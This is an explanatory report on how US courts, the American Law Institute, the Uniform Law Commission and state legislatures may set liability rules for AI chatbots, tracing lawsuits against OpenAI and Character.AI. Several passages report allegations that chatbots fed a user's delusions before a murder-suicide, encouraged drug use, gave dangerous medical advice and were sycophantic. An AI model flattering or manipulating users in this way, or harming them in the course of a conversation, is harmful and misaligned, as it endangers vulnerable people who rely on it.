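A federal trial judge can permit an early appeal when a legal question controls the case, judges could reasonably disagree about it, and answering it would help end the suit sooner. The appeals court must also agree to hear the appeal. In California's courts, a party can ask the Court of Appeal for a writ, which is an order requiring the trial judge to change a ruling. The court denies most of these requests without an opinion, but a successful one can save years.

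Federal courts can also send a question of state law to the state's highest court, a procedure called certification. The answer often takes a year or two and binds lower courts like that court's other decisions. States differ on which courts may ask. California and Florida accept questions from federal appeals courts but not from federal trial judges, so a case in either state has to reach a federal appeals court before a question can be certified.

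One suit against OpenAI could take this route. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions that she was spying on him. The bank handling her estate sued in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal suit in April 2026, reasoning that whether the chatbot contributed to a killing is a different question from whether it contributed to a suicide.

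Both estates bring strict liability and negligence claims (Daily Journal, 2026), so a state judge and a federal judge may each have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product under California law. If Judge Seeborg's ruling is appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, that court could ask the California Supreme Court to decide the question while the state suits are still in discovery.

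### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court that October. Her lawyers describe it as the first US wrongful death suit against an AI company.

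Character Technologies, the company behind the app, asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing that the chatbot was a service and that users had a First Amendment right to receive its output. In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims proceed, including strict liability and negligence. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), she treated the app as a product because Garcia's allegations concerned specific design features. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier, which is close to what Sharkey proposes for foundation model developers.

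Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' free speech rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, so the defence remained open. In July 2025 she refused the company's request for permission to appeal early. If she had agreed, the federal appeals court for Florida could have ruled on both questions or sent the product question to Florida's Supreme Court.

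The trial was due in November 2026, but that January, fifteen months into the case, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. Lawyers still cite Conway's opinion, and it may persuade other judges, but it doesn't bind them, even in her own courthouse. *Garcia* therefore set no binding rule and can't show how long the courts take to make one.

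### Settlement and arbitration

A company that expects many similar suits has a strong reason to settle the ones it might lose on appeal, because settling avoids a precedent that would govern the others. The family bringing a suit usually gains little from a precedent and cares more about the money and the end of the lawsuit. Their lawyers may want a landmark ruling, but the client decides whether to settle. A company can thus choose which cases reach the appeals courts, and will prefer those with unsympathetic plaintiffs or weak proof of causation.

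A company can reliably avoid a precedent by settling, but mostly only before the California Supreme Court grants review. After that, the court can decide the case even after the parties settle, if the question matters to the public.

Arbitration can prevent a precedent by keeping a dispute out of court. Many online services, including ChatGPT, have terms of use that send disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision binds only the parties. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce such clauses, but they work less well against the plaintiffs who have sued AI companies so far. A child may be able to void a contract, a parent suing over a death may never have accepted the terms, and the victim of a shooting did not. The woman with the damaged liver would be easier to send to arbitration, because she is an adult who accepted the terms herself.

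### Defences under federal law

State courts must apply federal defences even to claims under their own tort law. One such defence, Section 230, covers information that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its maker will find this defence harder to use than websites have. The maker might argue that the model learned from other people's writing or that the user's prompts shaped the answer. Plaintiffs in social media suits have avoided the defence by attacking features such as endless scrolling instead of particular posts, and the suits against chatbot makers also concentrate on design.

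Some judges have also become less receptive to the defence. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that sues technology companies, reports in its roundup for April 2026 that two federal appeals judges called for their full court to reconsider precedents that had widened the defence.

The First Amendment may be the more serious obstacle. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a case about a funeral protest, the Supreme Court rejected a tort verdict because the words that caused the injury were protected speech. If a chatbot's advice counts as speech, a court could treat advice to take a wrong dose much as the judges in *Winter* treated the mushroom guide. OpenAI has raised a free speech defense in the federal suit over the Florida State University shooting. A victim's widow argues that the amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield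 OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

A ruling on a free-speech or Section 230 defence applies more widely than a ruling on tort law. If the Supreme Court held that chatbot output is fully protected speech, its decision would immediately limit claims in all fifty states. A federal appeals court's view of Section 230 binds federal trial judges in its region, but state judges may disagree.

### The social media suits as a timetable

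The suits by teenagers, parents and school districts against social media companies are the closest to a finished example. They raise the same dispute over products and services as the AI suits, face the same federal defences, and involve some of the same lawyers. In October 2022 the federal courts sent their suits to one judge in northern California, and at about the same time California grouped its state suits before a Los Angeles judge. Each court prepared a few test cases, known as bellwether trials, instead of trying all the suits together. The verdicts help both sides estimate what the remaining suits are worth.

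| Step | Date | Months since October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judge rules on the main motion to dismiss | November 2023 | 13 |
| State judge denies summary judgment | November 2025 | 37 |
| First state trial begins | January 2026 | 39 |
| Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent | March 2026 | 41 |
| Ninth Circuit rejects immunity under Section 230 | August 2026 | 46 |
| Meta settles with the states | August 2026 | 46 |

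Judges have split over whether platforms are products, according to National Law Review. A California judge found Facebook "more akin to a service", while a federal judge declined to classify whole platforms and examined each challenged function. The federal judge's approach might suit chatbots. Under it, a memory feature that stores personal details could count as a product even if the conversation itself did not.

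The companies repeatedly raised Section 230 as a defense, and the state judge rejected it again when she sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Snap and TikTok settled with the first plaintiff before her trial, leaving Meta and YouTube to face the jury. In federal court, Meta and TikTok tried to end thousands of suits with one appeal, but a Ninth Circuit panel unanimously ruled against them on August 10, 2026 (Ars Technica, 2026, *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial*).

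Nine days later, the states' case against Meta, filed in October 2023, was due to go to trial. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* describes the planned jury as advisory, meaning its verdict would not have bound the judge. Meta, which had put the states' demands at more than $1.4 trillion, settled that month. The private plaintiffs continued towards another round of bellwether trials in state court.

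Nearly four years of litigation on this scale produced a verdict, a large settlement and an appellate ruling on a federal defence, but no decision from a state's highest court on what a platform owes its users. An appeal from the March verdict may lead to one, but it will probably concern negligence, since the judge had already thrown out the products claims and the winning plaintiff has little reason to revive them.

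### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, in what their law firm, Edelson (2026), calls the first wrongful death suit against the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents claim that OpenAI could already detect and stop dangerous conversations, and used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. The risk-utility test calls for this kind of safer-alternative argument.

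Seven more suits followed in November, for six adults and a 17-year-old. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, or too quick to flatter and agree with users (Fortune, 2025). Lawyers for the seven asked California's courts to coordinate their cases with the Raines'. They said the field had a "paucity of appellate authority" and warned that separate judges might rule inconsistently.

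Their motion, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describes five of the eight cases as wrongful death claims, over people aged 16 to 48. Four include negligence per se, a theory under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. The lawyers cite California's laws against manslaughter and assisting a suicide. If a court accepts this argument, it will move partway towards Ramakrishnan's proposal to draw new duties from criminal law.

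OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on February 3, 2026, for twelve suits from four counties. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused discovery motions and challenges to the complaints until a permanent judge took over. Coordination saves work overall, but it delays the case of the plaintiff who sued first. Murphy also named a single appellate district to review the cases, so one panel could settle a question for all of them.

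Six months later the plaintiffs had only just organised themselves. Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member committee, and warned them against disagreement and duplicated work (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. People have kept filing new suits. In one, the parents of Samuel Nelson, the student who died of an overdose, call ChatGPT a "drug coach" (Daily Journal, *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, 2026). In another, a Florida pastor blames the chatbot's medical advice for a delay in treatment that ended in a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

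By December 1, 2026, the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question in the suits was still whether ChatGPT is a product. In its filings, OpenAI calls it "a software-based service".

If these cases move at the pace of the social media suits, Schulman would rule on that question in spring 2027 and the first jury would return a verdict in mid-2029. An ordinary appeal would then end in 2031, and the California Supreme Court would decide in about 2033. A writ or a certified question in the Soelberg case could bring that decision forward by several years, and a general settlement could prevent it.

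### What the attorneys general can establish

A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue on behalf of the public. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against it in their own courts. The eight states prepared their complaints with the same outside lawyers, and the complaints share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

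The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying ChatGPT was safe when it knew of dangers. Their examples include bad medical advice and encouragement of delusions. They also object to the collection of children's data, and Iowa adds a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Among other states, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot that posed as a doctor, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for May 6, 2026* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

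State deception claims avoid much of what makes private suits difficult. A state generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, only that OpenAI misled consumers. OpenAI also can't use its terms of use to force a state into arbitration, because the state never agreed to them. The state can seek penalties and an order changing the company's conduct.

For the same reason, a finding that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety wouldn't settle the main tort questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI owed a duty of care to the woman with the damaged liver. A company could comply by saying less about safety. Penalties paid to a state wouldn't compensate her either, unless the state also won money for consumers.

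The suits could still help private plaintiffs in two ways. If a state's supreme court rejects the First Amendment or Section 230 defence in a deception case, its reasoning will also bind trial judges in that state's tort cases. And if a state wins at trial, some courts may stop OpenAI from disputing the same facts when an injured person sues. A settlement like Meta's has neither effect.

### Can strict liability arrive without a vote?

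Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, has argued that courts could extend strict liability to AI without any legislature voting for it. History supports him, since *Greenman* and most later adoptions of strict products liability needed no new statute. Applying that doctrine to chatbots would be a smaller step than creating it. A judge would only have to hold that a chatbot is a product, as Judge Conway did at an early stage of *Garcia*.

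If courts applied strict product liability to AI, the rule would be less strict than its name suggests, because most current suits concern design and warnings, where it is close to negligence. Making developers pay for every serious injury, however careful they had been, would require a different step, such as treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. No state's highest court has taken such a step.

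Judges cannot change the rules in every state. North Carolina bars strict liability in tort for products by statute, so the legislature would have to vote to change that. Other states define "product" by statute, which limits how broadly courts can interpret the term. Unlike the manufacturers of the 1960s, OpenAI, Meta and Google are contesting each point with large legal teams, and they can settle before an appeal. Legislators are also paying attention this time, and they can overrule a decision they dislike within a session or two.

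Ball is therefore right that no vote is needed in most states. But people can expect years of warning before the rules change, starting with a published appellate opinion, followed by a supreme court's decision to hear the case and then rulings in other states.

### Whether courts should decide technology policy

Many people accept that courts can change the rules but think they shouldn't. A jury sees one injured person but not the people the chatbot helped. It judges with hindsight, and the next jury may decide the opposite. Evidence about a single household can determine a verdict on a design that hundreds of millions of people use. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes. That evidence is relevant to causation, but not to how an app should work.

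A lawyer can point to the screws on Greenman's lathe, but it is much harder to identify the part of a language model that produced a wrong dose, or to prove that a different training method would have avoided the error without making the chatbot less useful. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. Trials also come late, so a verdict in 2029 would concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which few people will be using by then.

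Defenders of the courts answer that judges make policy whichever way they rule, since a ruling against the woman would leave her with the whole loss. Juries have long judged the design of cars and drugs with the help of expert witnesses. Discovery can also bring out facts that legislators rarely get, such as the results of a company's own tests before a release. In suits over another shooting, Edelson's clients allege that the gunman opened a second account and resumed the same conversations, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. A legislature writing a duty to report threats would want to know how often that happens.

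The objection is strongest where a court would have to specify a design, as it might in an order won by an attorney general. When a court awards damages, the company pays for the injury but can choose its own fix, such as a filter, a warning or a different model. Opacity is also less of a problem when the proposed alternative is outside the model. Plaintiffs can argue that a company should have checked a chatbot's dose against a drug database without explaining why the chatbot got it wrong.

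## Restatements and uniform acts

Judges adopted strict products liability quickly in the 1960s partly because the American Law Institute had written the rule in a form they could cite. A judge deciding whether a chatbot is a product has no such text. Two private bodies could write one: the Institute, which writes mainly for courts, and the Uniform Law Commission, which writes for state legislatures. The Institute began a project on AI liability in October 2024, and its members will probably not approve any part of it before May 2028. The Commission does not appear to have started one.

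### How the American Law Institute produces a text

A text becomes the position of the Institute only when both the Council, a board of about sixty people, and the members have approved it. The several thousand elected members vote at an annual meeting each May.

The American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle* describes the steps in a project. The director proposes a subject and one or more Reporters, usually law professors. If the Council or its executive committee agrees, the Reporters write a Preliminary Draft of one part. Two groups then criticise it. The Advisers are specialists the director chooses for their knowledge or point of view, and the Members Consultative Group is open to any member interested in the subject. The Reporters revise the text and submit it as a Council Draft. The Council can return it for more work or pass it to the members as a Tentative Draft, and the members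 can approve all, some or none of it.

The Reporters repeat this cycle for each part of the project, and a part can fail at any stage. In May 2026 the members approved most of a draft on corporate governance but sent one section back. In 2019 they argued for hours over a Restatement on consumer contracts, approved only its first section, and did not approve the full text until 2022.

Each section of a Restatement consists of a short rule, which lawyers call the black letter, followed by comments, examples and the Reporters' notes on their sources. Neither the Council nor the members vote on the notes, according to the American Law Institute's *How the Institute Works*. So the procedure still offers little protection against a Reporter overstating how many cases support a rule, as Prosser did for Section 402A in the 1960s.

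### Restatements and Principles

A Restatement is for courts and describes the common law as it stands, or as a court might properly state it. Principles are mainly for legislatures, government agencies and private organisations, and often take the form of best practices. The American Law Institute (2025) also addresses Principles to courts when a field is too new to have much established law.

The AI project is a Principles project for that reason. Its Reporter is Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, who said when it began that there were too few decided cases to restate. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a podcast interview, he said the text will look exactly like a Restatement, except that the notes will give reasoning where a Restatement would list precedents. He does not think this leaves him free to invent rules. He said the Institute's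 members would reject invented rules, and a court would have no reason to defer to them, because the Institute's expertise is in working out what existing law implies.

The nearest precedent is the Institute's Principles of the Law of Software Contracts. The Institute approved it in 2009 after about five years of work, and courts have rarely cited it since. One section would have made software sellers promise that their programs contained no serious hidden defects they knew about, and sellers could not have disclaimed the promise. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which seldom agreed, wrote a joint letter asking the Institute to delay, but the members approved the text.

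Principles have sometimes had more success with legislatures. West Virginia enacted a child custody rule from the Institute's drafts on family dissolution before the Institute published the final text.

### The project on civil liability for AI

Geistfeld traces the project to a conference that RAND and Carnegie hosted in Palo Alto after the release of ChatGPT because they thought AI companies were not taking safety seriously enough. The companies had assumed they would face no legal framework until Congress passed one, but Geistfeld and a few other tort scholars told them they could already be sued. Some industry participants said they would welcome clearer rules, and Geistfeld wrote a proposal with several of them and Carnegie. The Council approved it in October 2024. Ketan Ramakrishnan, whose defence of negligence for AI developers is discussed above, joined as associate reporter.

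The list of Advisers only partly supports critics who might say, given that history, that the industry is writing its own rules. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It also lists lawyers who represent injured people, scholars such as Sharkey and Green, and several judges, including Carolyn Kuhl, who presided over the first social media trial in Los Angeles. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who handles the federal social media suits, joined the consultative group, as did Michael Traynor, the son of the judge who wrote *Greenman*.

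The project covers physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage. It covers the woman with the damaged liver, but wouldn't if she had suffered only panic or lost only the price of the pills. According to the American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), copyright, defamation and privacy have their own Restatement projects, and the Institute may consider a wider scope later. The first phase deals with AI suppliers, mainly companies. Geistfeld has postponed work on the liability of people who use an AI system and harm someone else with it.

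The Advisers met in October 2025 and again on June 26, 2026. Geistfeld said that his first attempt to separate products from services was "received lukewarmly", so he and Ramakrishnan rewrote it. The second Preliminary Draft had eight sections. Five of them open the first chapter, which now covers AI models and systems instead of computer algorithms. The other three deal with products and services but, as the American Law Institute noted in its summer 2026 newsletter, did not yet define what makes an AI product defective. That question would decide most of the woman's design claim, and the project had not reached it two years after its launch. The next meeting of the Advisers was due on October 30, 2026.

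Geistfeld's account of why the first question is hard helps explain the pace. For decades courts didn't need to define a product, because products were physical objects. He thinks tangibility mattered because a manufacturer's safety decisions are fixed in the object, so a jury can judge the object without judging the manufacturer's conduct. Some judges in the social media suits instead treated the content of information as a service and the method of delivering it as a product. That distinction would defeat the woman's products claim, because a wrong dose is content, as is everything else a chatbot produces. Geistfeld wants a theory of which kinds of information function like products, and he published his own in October 2026. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), he argues that courts have been comparing AI output with physical goods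 without explaining why the comparison matters.

The draft will also have to divide responsibility among companies. Geistfeld would tie each company's duties to what it controls. Only a foundation model's developer can choose its basic training data. If a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on that model and the developer never sees the conversations, the chain, not the developer, can notice repeated wrong doses.

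This project will probably not recommend strict liability for all AI injuries. Like Abraham and Sharkey, Geistfeld thinks courts can often judge an AI system without looking inside it, for example by asking whether a careful person doing the same job would have acted that way. He told Consumer Finance Monitor that he expects strict liability to be necessary only for particular kinds of case in which the evidence is inaccessible. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the ALI Adviser, a website that follows the Institute's projects, includes the abstract of an article arguing that broad strict liability would make it much more expensive to compensate victims through insurance. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan had barely begun on causation by the spring of 2026, and Geistfeld expects it to be among the most contentious parts of the project. He points out that the duty of care means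 nothing if no victim can ever prove that an AI system caused an injury.

### How long the Institute takes

| Project | Start | Final approval by members | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement on products liability | 1992 | 1997 | 5 |
| Restatement on liability insurance | 2010 | 2018 | 8 |
| Restatement on copyright | 2014 | 2025 | 11 |
| Restatement on children and the law | 2015 | 2024 | 9 |
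| Restatement on tort remedies | 2019 | 2026 | 7 |
| Principles on high-volume civil cases | 2022 | In progress | – |
| Principles on civil liability for AI | 2024 | In progress | – |

The tort remedies project is the most useful comparison, because it covers one part of tort law and has only just finished. The Institute launched it in 2019, and the members approved large parts of it between 2022 and 2025 and the rest in May 2026, so the first approval took about three years. The project on high-volume civil cases, such as evictions and debt collection, is a Principles project like the one on AI. The Council approved it in October 2022, according to the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and the members approved its first four chapters 43 months later, in May 2026. At that speed, the AI project would have its first approved chapters in May 2028.

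The earliest possible date is May 2027, when the members meet in Houston. For that to happen, the Council would have to accept a draft within a few months of the October 2026 meeting, even though the Advisers had already sent back one version of the central chapter. Geistfeld expects the whole work to take "easily a decade", which means the mid-2030s. Earlier projects took about as long, with eleven years for copyright and nine for the Restatement on children and the law, which the Jenkins Law Library dates from 2015.

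The order of drafting matters more than the final date. The definitions and the line between products and services come first, so around 2028 the Institute could have an approved position on whether ChatGPT is a product. The California Supreme Court would reach that question in about 2033 if the ChatGPT cases keep to the usual timetable. A text on causation might come too late to help in those cases.

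The American Law Institute can move faster than usual. In recent years it has gathered small groups of experts from both parties to write short proposals, including one on the Electoral Count Act, which Congress reformed in 2022. That reform, however, concerned a single old statute that both parties wanted to fix. In the *ALI Reporter Fall 2025* (2025), the Institute's director, Diane Wood, listed AI liability among the urgent subjects on which it could make a difference, but the AI project is going through the ordinary procedure.

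### What courts do with these texts

A state's highest court can adopt one section of a Restatement and ignore the rest, and the section then binds that state's lower courts like any other precedent. The court needs a suitable case to do this, so the time between publication and adoption varies widely. In *Christakos v. Boyadjis* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court used a Restatement published in 2000 for its test of when a lawyer owes a duty to someone who isn't a client. Hawaii's Supreme Court adopted the Institute's standard for punitive damages in 2025, before the members had finished the Restatement that contains it.

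State courts also differ in how readily they adopt Restatement rules. Arizona courts generally follow a Restatement where the state has no law of its own. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused in 2014 to replace Section 402A with the 1998 Restatement. Adopting a rule from Principles is harder for a judge than adopting one from a Restatement, because the judge has to justify the rule on its merits.

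A draft may have some influence before it is final. Lawyers may cite a Tentative Draft once the Council and the members have approved it, but the American Law Institute's *Publications FAQ* tells them not to cite Preliminary Drafts or Council Drafts, which are not public. Geistfeld still expects judges to cite preliminary drafts, and says that he and Ramakrishnan chose the order of drafting with early influence in mind. Judge Schulman, who may rule on the product question in the ChatGPT cases in 2027, will probably have no approved text to rely on, but both sides' lawyers can quote both Reporters' published articles.

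### Fights over the Institute's authority

Companies paid little attention to Section 402A until courts had adopted it, but they now watch the Institute closely. ATRA, a tort reform lobbying group, has a page of complaints about the Institute, *American Law Institute*, where one opinion article accuses it of overstepping in contract law. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2015 that modern Restatements often describe the law as their drafters want it to be, and that courts should use them with caution.

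The hardest fight so far was over liability insurance. The Institute began that project as Principles and turned it into a Restatement in 2014. The ALI Adviser's *Liability Insurance Restatement* dates the first Preliminary Draft to 2011. Insurers objected that several sections favoured policyholders against the weight of the cases, and took this objection to the state legislatures. The members approved the text in May 2018. Within weeks Ohio enacted a statute declaring that the text did not represent the state's public policy. Michigan told its judges not to apply the text unless it matched existing Michigan law. North Dakota and Arkansas passed laws against it in 2019, and in the same year Texas provided that none of the Institute's Restatements is controlling in its courts.

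These statutes do less than their sponsors may have wanted, since a judge can usually still reach the same rule from the state's own precedents. But a cautious judge in those states can no longer adopt a rule just by citing the Restatement. Five states passed these statutes in little more than a year, while the Institute took eight years to write the text.

In the copyright dispute, the objectors took part in the project. Critics asked from the start why copyright needed a Restatement when a detailed federal statute already covers it. Some suggested a Principles project instead, according to the Federalist Society's *The ALI Copyright Project*, because Principles leave more room for saying what the law ought to be. In May 2025 four law professors resigned, and a few days later so did Keith Kupferschmid, who heads the Copyright Alliance, a group representing creators and copyright owners.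 He said that about half of the advisers and liaisons had resigned or were about to. His statement, reproduced on Currier's copyright policy blog, said that the Reporters ignored the Copyright Office and built the text around unusual decisions that limit protection. Christopher Sprigman, the Reporter, said that the text reflected how judges had actually decided. The Institute's members approved the text four days after Kupferschmid's statement. In February 2026, Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, sent the Institute fourteen questions about it.

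The resignations did not stop the vote, but they gave opponents something to quote in any court where the text comes up. The AI project is less open to the charge of misdescribing the law, since Geistfeld admits there is little law to describe, but it is more vulnerable to statutes like Ohio's. If the Institute decided in 2028 that chatbots are products, AI companies could ask friendly legislatures to reject the text before any court had relied on it.

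### How the Uniform Law Commission makes an act

The Commission dates from 1892. Its commissioners, about 350 of them, must be lawyers and work without pay. Anyone can propose a subject. If a proposal looks promising, a study committee spends a year or so considering whether the states need a common rule and would enact one. The executive committee then decides whether to appoint a drafting committee, which usually works for at least two years. Its meetings are open, and advisers from the American Bar Association attend, as do observers from industry and consumer groups.

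The whole Commission must then consider the act line by line at no fewer than two of its annual meetings, which are held in July. Each state has one vote on final approval, and an act needs the votes of a majority of the states present and of at least twenty states. The process usually takes three to five years from the first study to approval.

The commissioners then ask their state legislatures to pass the uniform act, and each legislature can amend, ignore or reject it. At least 26 legislatures have to pass the act, usually with the governor's signature, for it to reach a majority of the states. A court, by contrast, can adopt a section of a Restatement while deciding an ordinary case.

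### Acts that spread and acts that failed

| Act | Approved | First state | States that enacted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Commercial Code | 1951 | Pennsylvania, 1953 | 49 by 1968; Louisiana later took most of it |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | 1999 | California, 1999 | 49 |
| Uniform Comparative Fault Act | 1977 | Washington, 1981 | 2, with changes |
| Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) | 1999 | Virginia, 2000 | 2 |
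| Uniform Apportionment of Tort Responsibility Act | 2002 | None | 0 |

The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales, bank payments and secured loans, is the Commission's greatest success. The Commission and the Institute agreed to write it together in the early 1940s, and Pennsylvania enacted it in 1953. New York, the most important commercial state, then asked its own law revision commission to examine the Code. In 1956 that commission asked for extensive changes, and the sponsors rewrote it. In 1957 Massachusetts became the second state to enact it, and the twenty-sixth followed in about 1963. The first binding rule therefore took more than ten years, and adoption by a majority of states took about ten more. Banks and merchants who traded across state lines all wanted one set of rules, and hardly anyone stood to lose from it.

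The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives electronic records and signatures the same legal effect as paper ones. It took about two years to draft, and more than half the states had enacted it by 2001. Congress helped in June 2000 by passing a statute that had much the same effect nationwide but let a state replace the federal rule by enacting the uniform act as written. New York is the only state that still relies on a statute of its own.

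The Commission approved UCITA at the same annual meeting, in July 1999. The act set contract rules for software, and it would generally have made licence terms enforceable even if customers saw them only after paying. It began as a new part of the Commercial Code, but the Institute withdrew from the project in 1999 and the Commission went on alone. Consumer groups, libraries, many state attorneys general and some large business customers opposed it. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it, both in 2000. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont then passed laws to protect their residents from it, and the Commission stopped promoting it in 2003.

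The Comparative Fault Act is the closest to AI liability, since it is a tort act that covers strict products liability as well as negligence. It reduces an injured person's damages by that person's share of the blame. Only Washington and Iowa enacted versions of it. The number of states with some form of comparative fault still grew from a few in the late 1960s to about forty by the early 1980s, through their own statutes or through decisions such as the California Supreme Court's in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975). The Commission issued a second act on the subject, the Apportionment of Tort Responsibility Act, in 2002, and no state enacted it.

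Trial lawyers, insurers and manufacturers fight over tort rules in every legislature, and the compromise in each state reflects their relative strength there. These groups have no particular reason to want the same rules in every state. A company that sells chatbots nationwide might want uniform rules, but it can also ask Congress for them, and with a federal statute it would not have to lobby state by state.

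### The Commerce Department's model act of 1979

Despite its name, the Model Uniform Product Liability Act came from the federal government, not the Commission. Manufacturers' insurance premiums rose sharply in the mid-1970s, and in 1976 the Ford administration set up a task force to find out why. The Commerce Department published the resulting model act in October 1979 for states to adopt voluntarily. Under the act, manufacturers would be strictly liable for manufacturing defects. For designs and warnings, a jury would weigh the danger against the burden of avoiding it, much as the Institute would recommend in 1998.

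No state enacted the whole act. Connecticut drew on an early draft for its 1979 statute. Idaho borrowed heavily from the final text in 1980, and Washington and Kansas did so in 1981. After that, the model act, which had taken three years of federal work, spread little further.

The wording of the Model Uniform Product Liability Act may still matter for AI. Washington and Idaho copied its definition of a product, "any object possessing intrinsic value, capable of delivery" whole or in parts. A federal task force wrote that definition when product liability suits were about cars, drugs and machine tools. If Washington law governs the suit over the death of Bowen Wan, the Seattle woman who cut her epilepsy drug with ChatGPT's help, the judge will have to start from that definition.

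### The Commission and AI

The Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act of 2019 is the closest the Commission has come to an act on AI injuries. It deals mainly with who counts as the driver of a self-driving car under traffic law, leaves injury claims largely to existing law, and has made little progress in state legislatures.

The Commission has reasons to stay out of AI liability. Its policy is to avoid subjects so new that no state has experience of them, and subjects on which the states divide along political or economic lines. AI liability is becoming less new each year as states pass their own statutes, but the political division is not shrinking. The commissioners also have a reason to wait for the Institute's project, because they could later turn approved Principles into a statute instead of starting from nothing.

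The first public sign of a change would be a study committee, which the Commission lists with its other committees years before it approves an act. If the Commission appointed one in 2027 and kept to its usual pace, it would approve an act between 2030 and 2032. The first state could enact it a year later, unless its legislature had already settled the question in its own bill.

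## Changing the rules by state statute

State legislatures can make a first binding rule much sooner than courts can. California's legislature created a right to sue over companion chatbots less than nine months after a senator introduced the bill, while on the usual timetable the state's Supreme Court would not decide whether a chatbot is a product until about 2033. But most liability bills fail, and those that pass are usually narrow. The laws passed by late 2026 would do little for the woman whose chatbot tripled her painkiller dose.

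### From filing to effect

A legislator files a bill, and chamber leaders send it to one or more committees. A committee can hold a hearing, amend the bill and vote on whether to advance it. The full chamber then votes, and the other chamber repeats the process, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber. Both chambers must pass the same text. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and in most states it becomes law if the governor does neither.

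California's legislature meets for most of the year, in two-year sessions. Members file most of their bills by late February, and each chamber has until about the end of May to pass its own bills. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), lawmakers passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day of the 2026 session, and Governor Gavin Newsom then had 30 days to act on them. Colorado's part-time legislature meets for 120 days from January. Wilson (2026) explains in *Dozens of New Colorado Laws Went Into Effect Yesterday* that the state's ordinary laws take effect 90 days after the session ends because its constitution gives opponents that long to petition for a referendum.

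| Step in 2026 | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Session opens | January 5 | January 14 |
| Session ends | August 31 | May 13 |
| Governor's last day to act | September 30 | June 12 |
| Usual date of effect | January 1, 2027 | August 12, 2026 |

Legislatures can set a specific effective date for any bill, and they often do for AI bills. Some states have more restrictive legislative calendars than others. Oregon's session in even years lasts 35 days. Texas holds regular sessions only in odd years, so a bill that fails there in 2027 would normally have to wait until 2029. New York's legislature usually finishes in June but can wait months before sending a passed bill to the governor, whose deadline to act starts only when the bill arrives.

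### Where bills die

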